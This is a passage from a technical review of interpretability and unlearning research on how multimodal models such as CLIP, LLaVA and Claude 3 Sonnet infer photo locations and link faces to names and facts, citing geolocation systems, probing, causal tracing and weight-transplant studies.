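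These neurons show that the encoder connects different clues to the same region without a language backbone. A stretch of coniferous forest and a picture of a moose both activate the northern hemisphere neuron. The clues also include people's appearance, so a model that infers a location this way may be guessing from the people in the picture. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated one of the African neurons to different degrees. Flags and country names produced the strongest responses, but moderate responses were far more common and mostly reflected ethnicity.

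CLIP can also recognise a place for which researchers have found no dedicated neuron. In a post about the same research, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify OpenAI researchers' personal photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identified the neighbourhood. This evidence is anecdotal. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but couldn't find one, and they couldn't break the concept down into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco as a pattern across many neurons. If so, a developer couldn't remove CLIP's ability to recognise the city by deleting a single neuron.

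### Geolocation systems built on CLIP

Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023), in *GeoCLIP*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with one for coordinates. They kept CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder frozen and added two small trainable layers after it. The new location encoder turns any latitude and longitude into a vector of the same length as the image vector. To place a photograph $I$, the system compares it with a list $G$ of possible coordinates and picks the best match:

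$$\hat{g} = \arg\max_{g \in G} \; V(I) \cdot L(g)$$

where $V$ is the image encoder with its added layers and $L$ is the location encoder. Training works as it does for CLIP, with coordinates in place of captions. Because the encoder stayed frozen, any information that GeoCLIP uses about the scene must already have been in CLIP's features. The link from that information to a point on the globe, however, comes from the new training.

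GeoCLIP placed 34.47% of photographs within 25 km of the correct location on the Im2GPS3k benchmark, but only 3.1% on GWS15k. According to Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, most GWS15k images come from places absent from the training data. They argue that earlier systems owed their success to narrow collections of landmark pictures and failed to generalise to new places. GeoCLIP's lower accuracy on GWS15k fits that explanation, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

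Haas and colleagues changed the encoder itself when they built PIGEON. They started with the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, which LLaVA-1.5 also uses, and continued its training on captions generated from templates. Their earlier system, StreetCLIP, had already used such captions to improve CLIP's geolocation of places it had not trained on. For PIGEON they added captions about the climate, the season, the camera's compass direction and the side of the road on which people drive. This trains the encoder to detect the clues that people use to work out a location.

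PIGEON then divides the world into cells, which follow administrative borders where possible, and trains a linear layer to choose the right one. Ordinary training would treat every wrong cell as equally wrong. Haas and colleagues instead gave cell $i$ the target

$$y_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(c_i, x) - d(c^{*}, x)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $x$ is the true location, $c_i$ is the centre of cell $i$, $c^{*}$ is the centre of the correct cell, $d$ is the distance between two points on the Earth's surface, and $\tau$ is 75 km. If a cell's centre is 75 km farther from the true location than the correct cell's centre is, its target is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. At 750 km farther, the target is nearly zero. The model therefore gets credit for near misses, which makes sense for places but would make little sense for people's names.

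PIGEON placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km of the correct location when given a panorama of four street-level images. It ranked among the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where street photographs were taken. Its median error was 44.35 km, but a few guesses on the wrong continent raised its mean error to 251.6 km. A simpler version, with a plain CLIP encoder and a layer for choosing cells, had a mean error of 990.0 km. Besides using the new captions, PIGEON changed the cells and the training target and added a step that refines each guess, so the improvement can't be attributed to the captions alone.

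A second version, PIGEOTTO, takes a single image and was trained on more than four million photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia. It cut the median error on GWS15k to less than a fifth of the previous best. Neither PIGEON nor PIGEOTTO uses a language model when guessing a location, so these systems show that a CLIP-style encoder with only a few extra layers can infer locations far from any famous landmark.

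### Telling neighbouring districts apart

It is less clear how much of this ability CLIP has without adaptation. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested it on a harder task, with 9,085 street images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown and Santa Monica. These districts share a climate, road rules and a main language, so the clues that distinguish countries are of little use.

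CLIP chose the caption naming the correct district 39.03% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight districts. Training a classifier on the frozen features did not improve accuracy (38.52%). Accuracy rose to between 75.94% and 82.10% when Lee and colleagues let training change the encoder's computations.

The frozen encoder may hold more than these figures suggest. Lee and colleagues used simple probes, and they warn that a weak probe result doesn't prove the information is absent. The high scores may overstate how well the adapted encoders recognise the districts. Of the test images, 55.39% came from exactly the same coordinates as a training image, with the camera pointing in a different direction, and 79.68% came from within 50 metres of one. The encoders could have memorised particular corners. That would still count as knowledge of places, but it would be weak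 evidence of how well they would do on an unfamiliar street.

Lee and colleagues also erased one kind of clue at a time from the test images and counted how often the model's answer changed. For an encoder adapted with small added weights, removing vegetation changed 7.92% of answers, sky 5.65%, vehicles 1.91% and text 1.83%. No single kind of clue seems to be indispensable. The percentages don't rank the clues by importance, though, because they count any changed answer, whether or not the change was a mistake, and because text usually covers less of a picture than sky does.

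### What step-by-step reasoning may add

A full multimodal model can describe the clues before it answers. *From Pixels to Places*, a 2025 benchmark, requires models to justify each guess with evidence in separate categories, including landmarks, visible text and cultural indicators such as architecture. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which the model first picks out signs, buildings, plants and terrain, then matches them against its knowledge of the world. Some models also call external tools, and then the decisive fact may be in neither the encoder nor the backbone.

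A language backbone could help identify a location. Suppose the encoder conveys that cars drive on the left and eucalyptus trees line the road, but doesn't link either clue to a country. A backbone that had learned from text which countries drive on the left and where eucalyptus grows could narrow down the location, even if it had never trained on a picture of the place.

Lee and colleagues showed that the visual half of this process can work without place names. They replaced the district names in CLIP's captions with descriptions of each district's architecture, vegetation and streets. The unadapted model was still right 36.24% of the time, close to its 39.03% with names. When they assigned the descriptions to the wrong districts, accuracy fell to 11.15%. The researchers supplied the knowledge of what each district looks like, but a language backbone could supply similar knowledge learned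 from travel writing or guidebooks. An earlier system, *G^3* (2022), similarly combined image features with the text of a guidebook.

However, a written list of clues is weak evidence that the model used them. The encoder may already have linked the scene to Australia, and the backbone may mention eucalyptus only because it makes a plausible explanation. *GeoRC* (2026) benchmarks these chains of reasoning, but a chain could be sensible even if the model reached its answer another way. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without the written reasoning would measure what the reasoning adds, and a probe on the same model's encoder would show how much location information was available beforehand.

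Comparing a full model with a separate geolocation system gives a less clear answer to this question. *LLMGeo* (2024) tests GeoCLIP beside LLaVA-1.5 and several other multimodal models. GeoCLIP and LLaVA-1.5 both use versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, but GeoCLIP was trained on photographs paired with coordinates, while LLaVA was trained to answer questions. If one did better, the reason could be its training data rather than whether it has a language backbone.

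### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Language models have their own representations of landmarks. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a multimodal model from the AI company Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal vectors as sums of a few reusable patterns called features. For an activation vector $x$, the approximation is

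$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. One of its features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages they tried, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The same feature responded to photographs of the bridge, so by the model's middle layer, a picture of the bridge and its name activate some of the same internal pattern.

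Templeton and colleagues then set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore affect what the model writes, which a probe could not have shown.

This still doesn't show where the model links the bridge's appearance to its name. Either the vision side of the model or the earlier layers of the language model could make that link, and the same feature would be active halfway through in both cases. Turning the feature up shows that it is enough to steer the answer. To find out whether the model needs the feature to recognise the bridge, researchers would have to turn it down while the model processes a photograph and see whether it still names the bridge.

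The feature is also less specific than its name suggests. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues accept that weak activations are less specific, but point out that strong ones have the most influence on what the model does. If a developer suppressed the feature entirely to remove a model's knowledge of the bridge, this could affect other landmarks, and other features would still respond to the bridge, including one for famous tourist attractions in general, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

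Anthropic's summary of the research also mentions a feature for San Francisco, a concept for which OpenAI's researchers could find no neuron in CLIP. The two studies used different models and different methods. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns across many neurons, and for 82% of the features in a smaller autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron whose correlation with the feature was above 0.3. This makes it more plausible that CLIP, too, represents San Francisco as a pattern across many neurons.

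### What carries over from faces

Findings about celebrities probably apply fairly well to famous landmarks, because CLIP learned about both from captions and its encoder can compare photographs of either without using names. The evidence for landmarks is less direct, though, because Country211 and the distance benchmarks measure whether a system finds the right area, not how often CLIP names a particular building correctly.

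The comparison between faces and places fails for places that aren't famous. CLIP can't name a private person from a portrait if no caption linked their face to their name. But an unknown street's plants, buildings and road markings resemble those of other streets nearby, so a model can narrow down its location without having trained on it, as PIGEOTTO's results on mostly unseen places show.

This is also why erasing a landmark's name would leave location inference largely intact. Suppose a model compares San Francisco with everywhere else, and treats the clues in a photograph as independent once the location is given. Then

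$$\frac{P(S \mid c_1, \dots, c_n)}{P(\bar{S} \mid c_1, \dots, c_n)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\bar{S})} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_k \mid S)}{P(c_k \mid \bar{S})}$$

where $S$ means that the photograph comes from San Francisco, $\bar{S}$ means that it does not, and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the clues. Say the odds start at 1 to 1,000. The bridge multiplies them by 10,000, the style of the houses by 50, and Californian number plates by 40. With all three clues, the odds are 20,000 to 1 in favour of San Francisco. If unlearning removes everything the model knows about the bridge, they are still 2 to 1 in favour. The real clues aren't independent and these numbers are invented, but removing one clue takes out only one factor.

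Erasing only a landmark's name would do even less. A model that lost the words "Golden Gate Bridge" could still connect the sight of the bridge with San Francisco, then work out the name from the city, the bridge's appearance and what it has read. To test whether a model has forgotten a landmark, researchers should therefore ask it for the city as well as the name. To test location inference, they should also include photographs of the surrounding area with the landmark out of view.

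Removing location inference altogether would mean removing the model's ability to recognise visual clues or to connect them with regions. A model that could no longer recognise plants, read signs or distinguish building styles would be worse at describing almost any outdoor photograph. With a face, a developer can at least target one person's appearance and name, but the knowledge used to place a photograph in a city is spread over thousands of ordinary things, most of which the model needs for other tasks.

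## What does the language backbone add to what the encoder sees?

To answer "Where was this person born?" from a photograph, a multimodal model has to recognise the person and then recall their birthplace. The birthplace probably comes from the backbone's text training, but the link between the face and the person could form in the encoder, the projector or the backbone.

Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the model needs the answer to one question (who is this?) before it can answer another (where were they born?). Let $r$ be the share of pictures whose subject the model recognises, $q$ its accuracy on factual questions about those subjects, and $g$ its accuracy on the remaining questions, where it has to guess. Then

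$$P(\text{correct}) = r\,q + (1 - r)\,g$$

A study that discards every picture the model fails to recognise measures only $q$, while one that counts all errors also reflects $r$. The two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about which step is harder without contradicting each other.

### Asking with a picture or a name

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 pictures of popular entities, for *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. About 64% are celebrities, 18% are landmarks, and the rest are paintings and brand logos. They first asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked factual questions about each subject twice, once with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with only the picture.

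The table gives the average percentage of correct answers per entity. LLaVA-MORE is a later model with LLaVA's design and Llama 3.1 as its backbone.

| Model | Entities recognised | From the picture | From the name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6 | 37.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 17.6 |
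| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

All five models did worse from the picture, although each had already named the subject. On questions about a spouse, parent, sibling or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. In those cases the model had evidently recognised the person but failed to identify the relative.

Qwen2-VL's small average gap understates its gap for faces. Its accuracy on celebrities fell from 54.4% with the name to 41.8% with the picture, but on landmarks it fell only from 48.9% to 47.4%. On paintings it did 16.8 points better with the picture, which lowers the average gap. Cohen and colleagues suggest that seeing a painting lets the model make a more informed guess. Pictures of people can help in the same way, as when a French team shirt suggests that the player speaks French.

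Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, used stricter controls. They kept a question only if the model could name the subject of the picture, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer when given neither. Across seven models, accuracy was 84.70% when only the text identified the subject and 42.05% when only the picture did. The subjects were landmarks, foods, everyday objects and handwritten digits, so the study doesn't measure the gap for pictures of people. In the digit questions, the models had to add or multiply a digit and another number. They were right 98.66% of the time when the digit was typed but only 31.28% when it was in a picture. They had recognised the digit and could do the arithmetic, so the difficulty must lie in connecting the two.

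Cohen and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B could name only 294 of the about 9,800 celebrities in PopVQA (3%), while Qwen2-VL could name 1,240 (13%). CLIP scored 88.7% in Rubab and colleagues' test, but that test only required choosing from 500 names, and its celebrities may have been more famous. Some of LLaVA's failures may also be refusals. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that LLaVA's encoder distinguishes many celebrities whom LLaVA can't name.

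Something similar happens with objects. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reports that multimodal models built on CLIP classify images much less accurately than CLIP itself. These models contain the necessary information, but they can use it only for classes common enough in their multimodal training. If the same holds for people, a model could fail to name someone simply because its multimodal training rarely included that person.

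### Changing only the encoder

The two versions of LLaVA-MORE have the same backbone but different encoders. The choice of encoder made little difference to the gap, which was 16.3 points with CLIP and 17.6 with SigLIP, but it affected recognition more. Cohen and colleagues write that the SigLIP version recognised considerably more entities, but by their own counts it recognised fewer, 660 against 844 for the CLIP version.

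Most of this difference comes from logos and landmarks. The model recognised 364 brands and 212 landmarks with CLIP, compared with 237 and 149 with SigLIP. It recognised slightly fewer celebrities with CLIP (128) than with SigLIP (136), even though CLIP was almost twice as accurate at naming celebrities in Rubab and colleagues' test. The CLIP version should have named many more if the backbone simply passed on the encoder's links between faces and names. But both versions named only slightly more than 1% of the celebrities in PopVQA, so the main limit was probably in how the projector and the backbone used the encoder's output.

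### Why late recognition could hurt recall

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how language models recall facts. A backbone is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the input, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text-only models found that when a question names an entity, the MLPs in the early layers add facts about it to the vectors at the positions of its name. Later layers carry the relevant fact to the end of the input, where the model writes its answer.

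Suppose a picture shows the Perito Moreno Glacier, and a model's layers 3 to 8 would add "Argentina" if they received the glacier's name. If the model recognises the glacier only at layer 18, those layers have already run without the name, and they can't run again before the model produces its next word. On this account, the backbone stores the fact and the model recognises the subject, but too late for the earlier layers to retrieve the fact.

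Venhoff and colleagues first compared 14 multimodal models with their text-only backbones. If a model had no separate backbone, they compared it with the same model given a name instead of a picture. They used 1,000 questions per model and discarded pictures whose subject the model misidentified. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models, both when they answered directly and when the prompt asked them to reason first.

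| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The comparison is only approximate for the two LLaVA-1.5 models, because Venhoff and colleagues used Llama 2 chat models instead of Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's backbone.

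To find out which layers contribute to recall, they added random noise to the tokens that identify the entity, which are the name in a text-only model and the visual tokens in a multimodal one. For each attention and MLP component they then computed

$$a = \left| \sum_d G_d \left( H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{noisy}} \right) \right|$$

where $H_d$ is the $d$-th number in the component's output, with or without noise, and $G_d$ measures how strongly a small change in that number would affect the distance between the noisy answer and the original one. A high $a$ means that restoring the component's original output would probably do a lot to repair the answer. This is a fast approximation to causal tracing, which would need a separate run for each component.

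In all the text-only backbones, the components that scored highly were in early layers at the positions of the name and in middle-to-late layers at the end of the input. The LLaVA models used only the second group when they answered from pictures. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, used both.

Venhoff and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer to predict what a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was high from the first layers. Gemma was trained on images and text together from the beginning, and Qwen2.5-VL had far more multimodal training than LLaVA, which may explain why they recognise subjects in earlier layers.

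The probes covered 50 ImageNet classes, which are kinds of objects and animals, so they don't show at which layer a model recognises a particular person. Their input was the average of the vectors at the positions of the question's words. Low accuracy in LLaVA's early layers therefore means that the object's identity has not yet reached those positions, though it could already be present at the positions of the visual tokens.

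### Identity in the visual tokens

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (*Line of Sight*, 2025) probed those positions in LLaVA-NeXT, another model with a CLIP encoder. They averaged the vectors at the image positions and trained probes to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes. Throughout the backbone, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of some vision encoders. So an object's class can be available in the visual tokens from the start, even if it reaches the question's words only later.

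Cohen and colleagues measured when the information needed to name a picture's subject leaves the image positions. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of pictures, such as one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at the image positions in one run with those from the other. The model always named the subject of the inserted vectors when they did this at any layer up to 14, but usually kept the original name when they did it after about layer 20. By then, more than halfway through the backbone's 32 layers, the information had already moved to the text positions.

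In a second experiment, the researchers froze the vectors at the image positions from an early layer until layer 20, while the rest of the backbone could still read them. When they froze LLaVA-MORE's vectors from the first layer, the SigLIP version still named almost half of the entities it had previously recognised, and the CLIP version more than 30%. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing at these positions before it could name as many.

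For a large share of entities, then, the backbone can name them using the vectors from the encoder and projector, without processing the visual tokens further. These vectors don't have to contain the name, though, because the backbone could still supply it at the text positions.

The same experiment also complicates the timing explanation. The gap between pictures and names was slightly larger for entities that LLaVA-MORE could name from early visual tokens than for other entities (18.2 points versus 15.4 in the CLIP version, and 18.3 versus 17.0 in the SigLIP version). It should have been smaller if early recognition made facts easier to recall. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present early but reaches the question too late to help. That would reconcile their result with the probes in *Too Late to Recall*, but it would also mean improving the encoder might not close the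 gap.

### Supplying the missing recall

Venhoff and colleagues tested their explanation by supplying what was missing from the early layers. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that the model got wrong and its text-only backbone got right. They ran the backbone with the entity's name, saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the name's token positions, and inserted them into the multimodal model's early layers. The multimodal model has no token positions for the name, so they estimated where inserting the outputs would help most. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers.

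Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, so choosing the right position accounts for about 19 percentage points. That may be an overestimate, because the reported result is the best of several ranges of layers. The inserted vectors may also have contained the answer, since they came from a model that had been given the name. The result shows that LLaVA benefits from the output of early recall, but it is weaker evidence that late recognition prevents recall.

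Another of their experiments tested more directly whether recognition happens too late. They copied LLaVA's own vectors at the image positions from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the early MLPs a more processed representation of the image. If lateness were the only problem, this should have helped, but it corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than the random insertions did. One possible reason is that early MLPs can recall facts only from vectors that resemble words, and LLaVA's later image vectors may still not resemble them closely enough.

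Asking the model to write out its reasoning is a more natural fix. Once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of the text, and the early layers can process it like any other name. In the table above, reasoning raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy with pictures from 36% to 48%, while the text-only backbone gained only four points. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers. At least for the larger models, writing down the name before recalling the fact closes much of the gap.

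### Reasoning models mostly fail at recognition

Many current models reason by default before they answer. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, on the 1,257 test questions of the ViQuAE benchmark. The questions ask for a fact about an entity that only the picture identifies. Another language model read each wrong answer and its reasoning to judge whether the tested model had misidentified the entity.

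On average, 76.3% of the errors involved misidentification. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. So in roughly two thirds of all errors, the model had the fact but didn't recognise what was in the picture. The earlier studies discarded misidentified pictures, but Min and colleagues kept them, so their result reflects $r$ as well as $q$. It is compatible with the earlier results and with the idea that reasoning helps a model recall facts once it has the right name.

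Models sometimes fail questions that they answer correctly on other attempts. Min and colleagues took questions that a model got right in some but not all of eight attempts, and inserted a written clue into one failed attempt just before the first wrong guess. For an aerial photograph of Syracuse University, the clue might be that the white domed stadium is the Carrier Dome. The clues raised the share of correct identifications by 13.3 percentage points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1.

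These clues don't show how well the models recognise appearance alone. Min and colleagues kept only clues from which another language model could name the entity without the picture, so the backbone could sometimes have named it from the clues too. The knowledge that connects the Carrier Dome to Syracuse may come from text, as with the clues to a photograph's location. A tightly cropped portrait of a stranger offers no comparable clue.

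Min and colleagues also trained two models to look for such clues, adjusting only the language backbone and keeping the vision encoder frozen. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at naming the entities in ViQuAE rose from 41.6% to 45.4%, even though none of the test entities appeared in the training data. The encoder's output did not change, so the backbone must have learned to use it better. This modest improvement shows that recognition failures do not always originate in the encoder.

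Factual questions are also an unreliable test of recognition. Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B named 41.6% of the entities in ViQuAE but answered 55.9% of the factual questions about them. Even if it had answered every question about an entity it could name, it would still have answered about a quarter of the others correctly:

$$g \geq \frac{0.559 - 0.416}{1 - 0.416} \approx 0.24$$

This estimate assumes that the wording of the factual questions didn't help the model identify the entity. Either way, a model's correct statement about someone in a picture is weak evidence that it recognised their face.

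### How a text-only model can name what is in a picture

CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its image vectors could already contain links to names. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examined a model whose encoder, BEIT, learned from images alone and whose backbone, GPT-J, learned from text alone. Both stayed frozen while a linear projector between them was trained on captioned images. The combined model could still write captions about as well as one with a CLIP encoder.

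Schwettmann and colleagues first checked whether the projector had turned the picture into words by looking up the word vectors closest to each visual token. These words matched the picture no better than words chosen with random vectors. They then searched GPT-J's MLPs for neurons that strongly influenced the first noun in the caption. Many of these neurons responded to a particular kind of object and raised the probability of related words. One responded to horses and made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of the backbone's 28.

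To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers switched off the 6,400 highest-scoring ones, out of more than 450,000, and the probability of the original noun fell by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. A language model that has never trained on images can therefore turn visual features into words with neurons it developed for text.

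This makes it plausible that a backbone could attach a name to a face after the encoder has processed the image. It also fits Rubab and colleagues' finding that face recognisers trained without text can name celebrities through CLIP's text encoder. But Schwettmann and colleagues tested only common objects, such as horses, in one model. Its projector was also trained on CC3M, the caption set without people's names, so the model had little opportunity to link faces to names.

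The claim that visual tokens have no word-like meaning when they enter the backbone also depends on the method used to interpret them. *LatentLens* (2026) compares three such methods inside language models. Fewer than a quarter of the visual tokens had a clear meaning in the early layers under a method that treats each layer's vectors as predictions of the next word, while 60% to 85% did at almost every layer under the paper's own method. Some of the meaning that seems to come from translation inside the backbone may therefore already be present in its input, in a form older methods don't detect.

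### What probes in the backbone leave open

If probe accuracy rises from one layer of the backbone to the next, it is tempting to conclude that the backbone has recognised something the encoder missed. But the backbone may only have made the encoder's information easier to read. Suppose that an encoder describes every portrait with two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The numbers are equal in portraits of Ana and different in portraits of Ben. No linear probe on these numbers can separate the two people perfectly, because Ana's portraits sit at two opposite corners of a square and Ben's at the other two. If the backbone's first layer multiplies the numbers together, a probe on the product will be right every time:

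$$z_1 z_2 = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for Ana} \\ -1 & \text{for Ben} \end{cases}$$

The backbone does contribute, since the model might not be able to name Ana without it. But the encoder's output already contained everything that distinguishes Ana from Ben, and anyone with access to that output could learn to do the multiplication.

The high accuracy in the first layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore better evidence about the encoder than about the backbone. Very little of the backbone has run by then, so the encoder and projector must have delivered the object's class in a nearly readable form. In LLaVA, the late rise in accuracy at the question's positions could reflect slow movement of information that the encoder also supplied. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point about such studies, which trace how a backbone uses a representation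 the encoder has already built.

A clearer test would train probes with the same pictures and labels at every stage, from the encoder's output through the visual tokens to the words of the question. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this with diagrams. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compares LLaVA-OneVision's backbone with the original SigLIP, the encoder that the model's developers started from. The backbone refines the visual information it receives but still does worse than the original SigLIP on three of six tasks, such as separating an object from its background. Neither comparison concerns identity, and even probes on portraits would measure only whether faces can be told apart, not whether the model associates them with names.

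Two other studies suggest that models often fail to use information they have. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) finds that errors come mainly from models not using the visual evidence they have, rather than from the evidence being missing. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models are much better at matching faces and objects they can name than unfamiliar ones, even when their internal vectors contain enough information to match both. A model that can't match two portraits of a stranger may therefore still have an encoder that can tell strangers apart.

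## Where do weight-editing experiments locate knowledge of a person?

Probes show what researchers can read from a model's vectors, but not which weights the model needs for its answer. To find out, researchers can overwrite activations during a run, copy weights from one model into another, or retrain some of the weights and see which answers disappear. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) did all three in *Where Identity Lives* and concluded that a multimodal model stores knowledge of people mainly in the MLPs of the backbone's early and middle layers.

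Those people were synthetic identities from MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 500 such identities, each with a portrait from a face generator, a biography written by GPT-4o and 14 questions about facts such as where the person lives or works. Half of the questions come with the portrait and half are text only. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 500 profiles, then try to make it forget some of them.

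### Tracing a face through the backbone

Ko and colleagues applied causal tracing to a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. The clean run uses the right portrait and the question "Where does this person live?", the corrupted run uses someone else's portrait with the same question, and the restored run puts one component's clean activations back into the corrupted one. They score each run by the log-probability of the whole correct answer,

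$$S = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, q)$$

where $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $I$ the image and $q$ the question. A component's indirect effect is the score that it recovers:

$$\text{IE}_{m,\ell,g} = S^{\text{restored}}_{m,\ell,g} - S^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ is the type of component (such as an MLP or attention), $\ell$ is the layer, and $g$ is a group of positions, such as all the visual tokens. If the score is −10 in the corrupted run and −6 after the researchers restore an MLP, the indirect effect is 4, and the correct answer becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely. To trace names, they used text questions and swapped the name instead of the portrait.

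The MLPs had the largest effect at the visual tokens in layers 7 to 12 for faces, and at the name tokens in layers 0 to 5 for names. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers at the last input position, where the model begins its answer. Ko and colleagues suggest that a name can take effect early through its written form, whereas the backbone must first combine information about a face across many visual tokens.

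The result for faces fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that the information needed to name a picture's subject is still at the image positions around layer 14 and has mostly left them by layer 20. It fits less well with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that LLaVA relied mainly on components at the end of the input when answering from pictures. Venhoff and colleagues used real entities and added noise to the visual tokens instead of swapping the picture, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

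This trace covers only the backbone. The clean and corrupted runs differed only in the picture, so restoring every vector at the image positions where they enter the backbone would have made the two runs identical. The encoder must therefore pass on everything that distinguishes the two people, and the trace shows only where the backbone uses it.

### Transplanting weights

A component can have a large effect merely because it passes on information from elsewhere. To test for storage, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original LLaVA, which had never trained on these people. If the copied weights hold the knowledge, the original model should gain it. They copied either the MLP weights or the attention weights of all layers from 0 to $N$, and measured the transplant gain

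$$\Delta(m, N) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[ S_{\theta_{\text{tr}}(m,N)} - S_{\theta_{\text{pre}}} \right]$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model, $\theta_{\text{tr}}$ is the model after the transplant, and the average covers the forget set $D_f$.

Copying only the MLP weights produced about 79% of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so their contributions must partly duplicate each other. Copying an additional layer of MLP weights helped most between layers 8 and 15, which overlaps with the range that mattered for faces in the trace.

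The 79% is a share of the gain from transplanting the backbone's MLPs and attention together. Ko and colleagues did not transplant the encoder or the projector, so their comparison can't show how much either contributes. Some of the gain may also come from something other than knowledge of people. Fine-tuning teaches a model the benchmark's style of answer, and a score that covers every word of the answer rises when the model learns to begin with "This person lives in". The trace avoids this problem because all three runs use the same fine-tuned model.

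Ko and colleagues' transplant method follows *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which replaces chosen weights in a pretrained language model with those from a fine-tuned one only while the model processes particular tokens. Their transplant changes the weights for all tokens, so it can't show whether the MLPs contribute at the visual tokens or at the words of the question.

### Which weights identity shares with vision

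Their third analysis concerns side effects. An edit that removes a person's home town should leave the model able to describe the person's hair. For each portrait, Ko and colleagues asked questions that require stored knowledge and questions that the picture alone can answer. They estimated how much each weight $\theta_j$ matters to each kind of question with a measure called Fisher information:

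$$F_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q^{(c)}}\!\left[ \left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_j} \right)^{\!2} \right], \qquad c \in \{\text{knowledge}, \text{visual}\}$$

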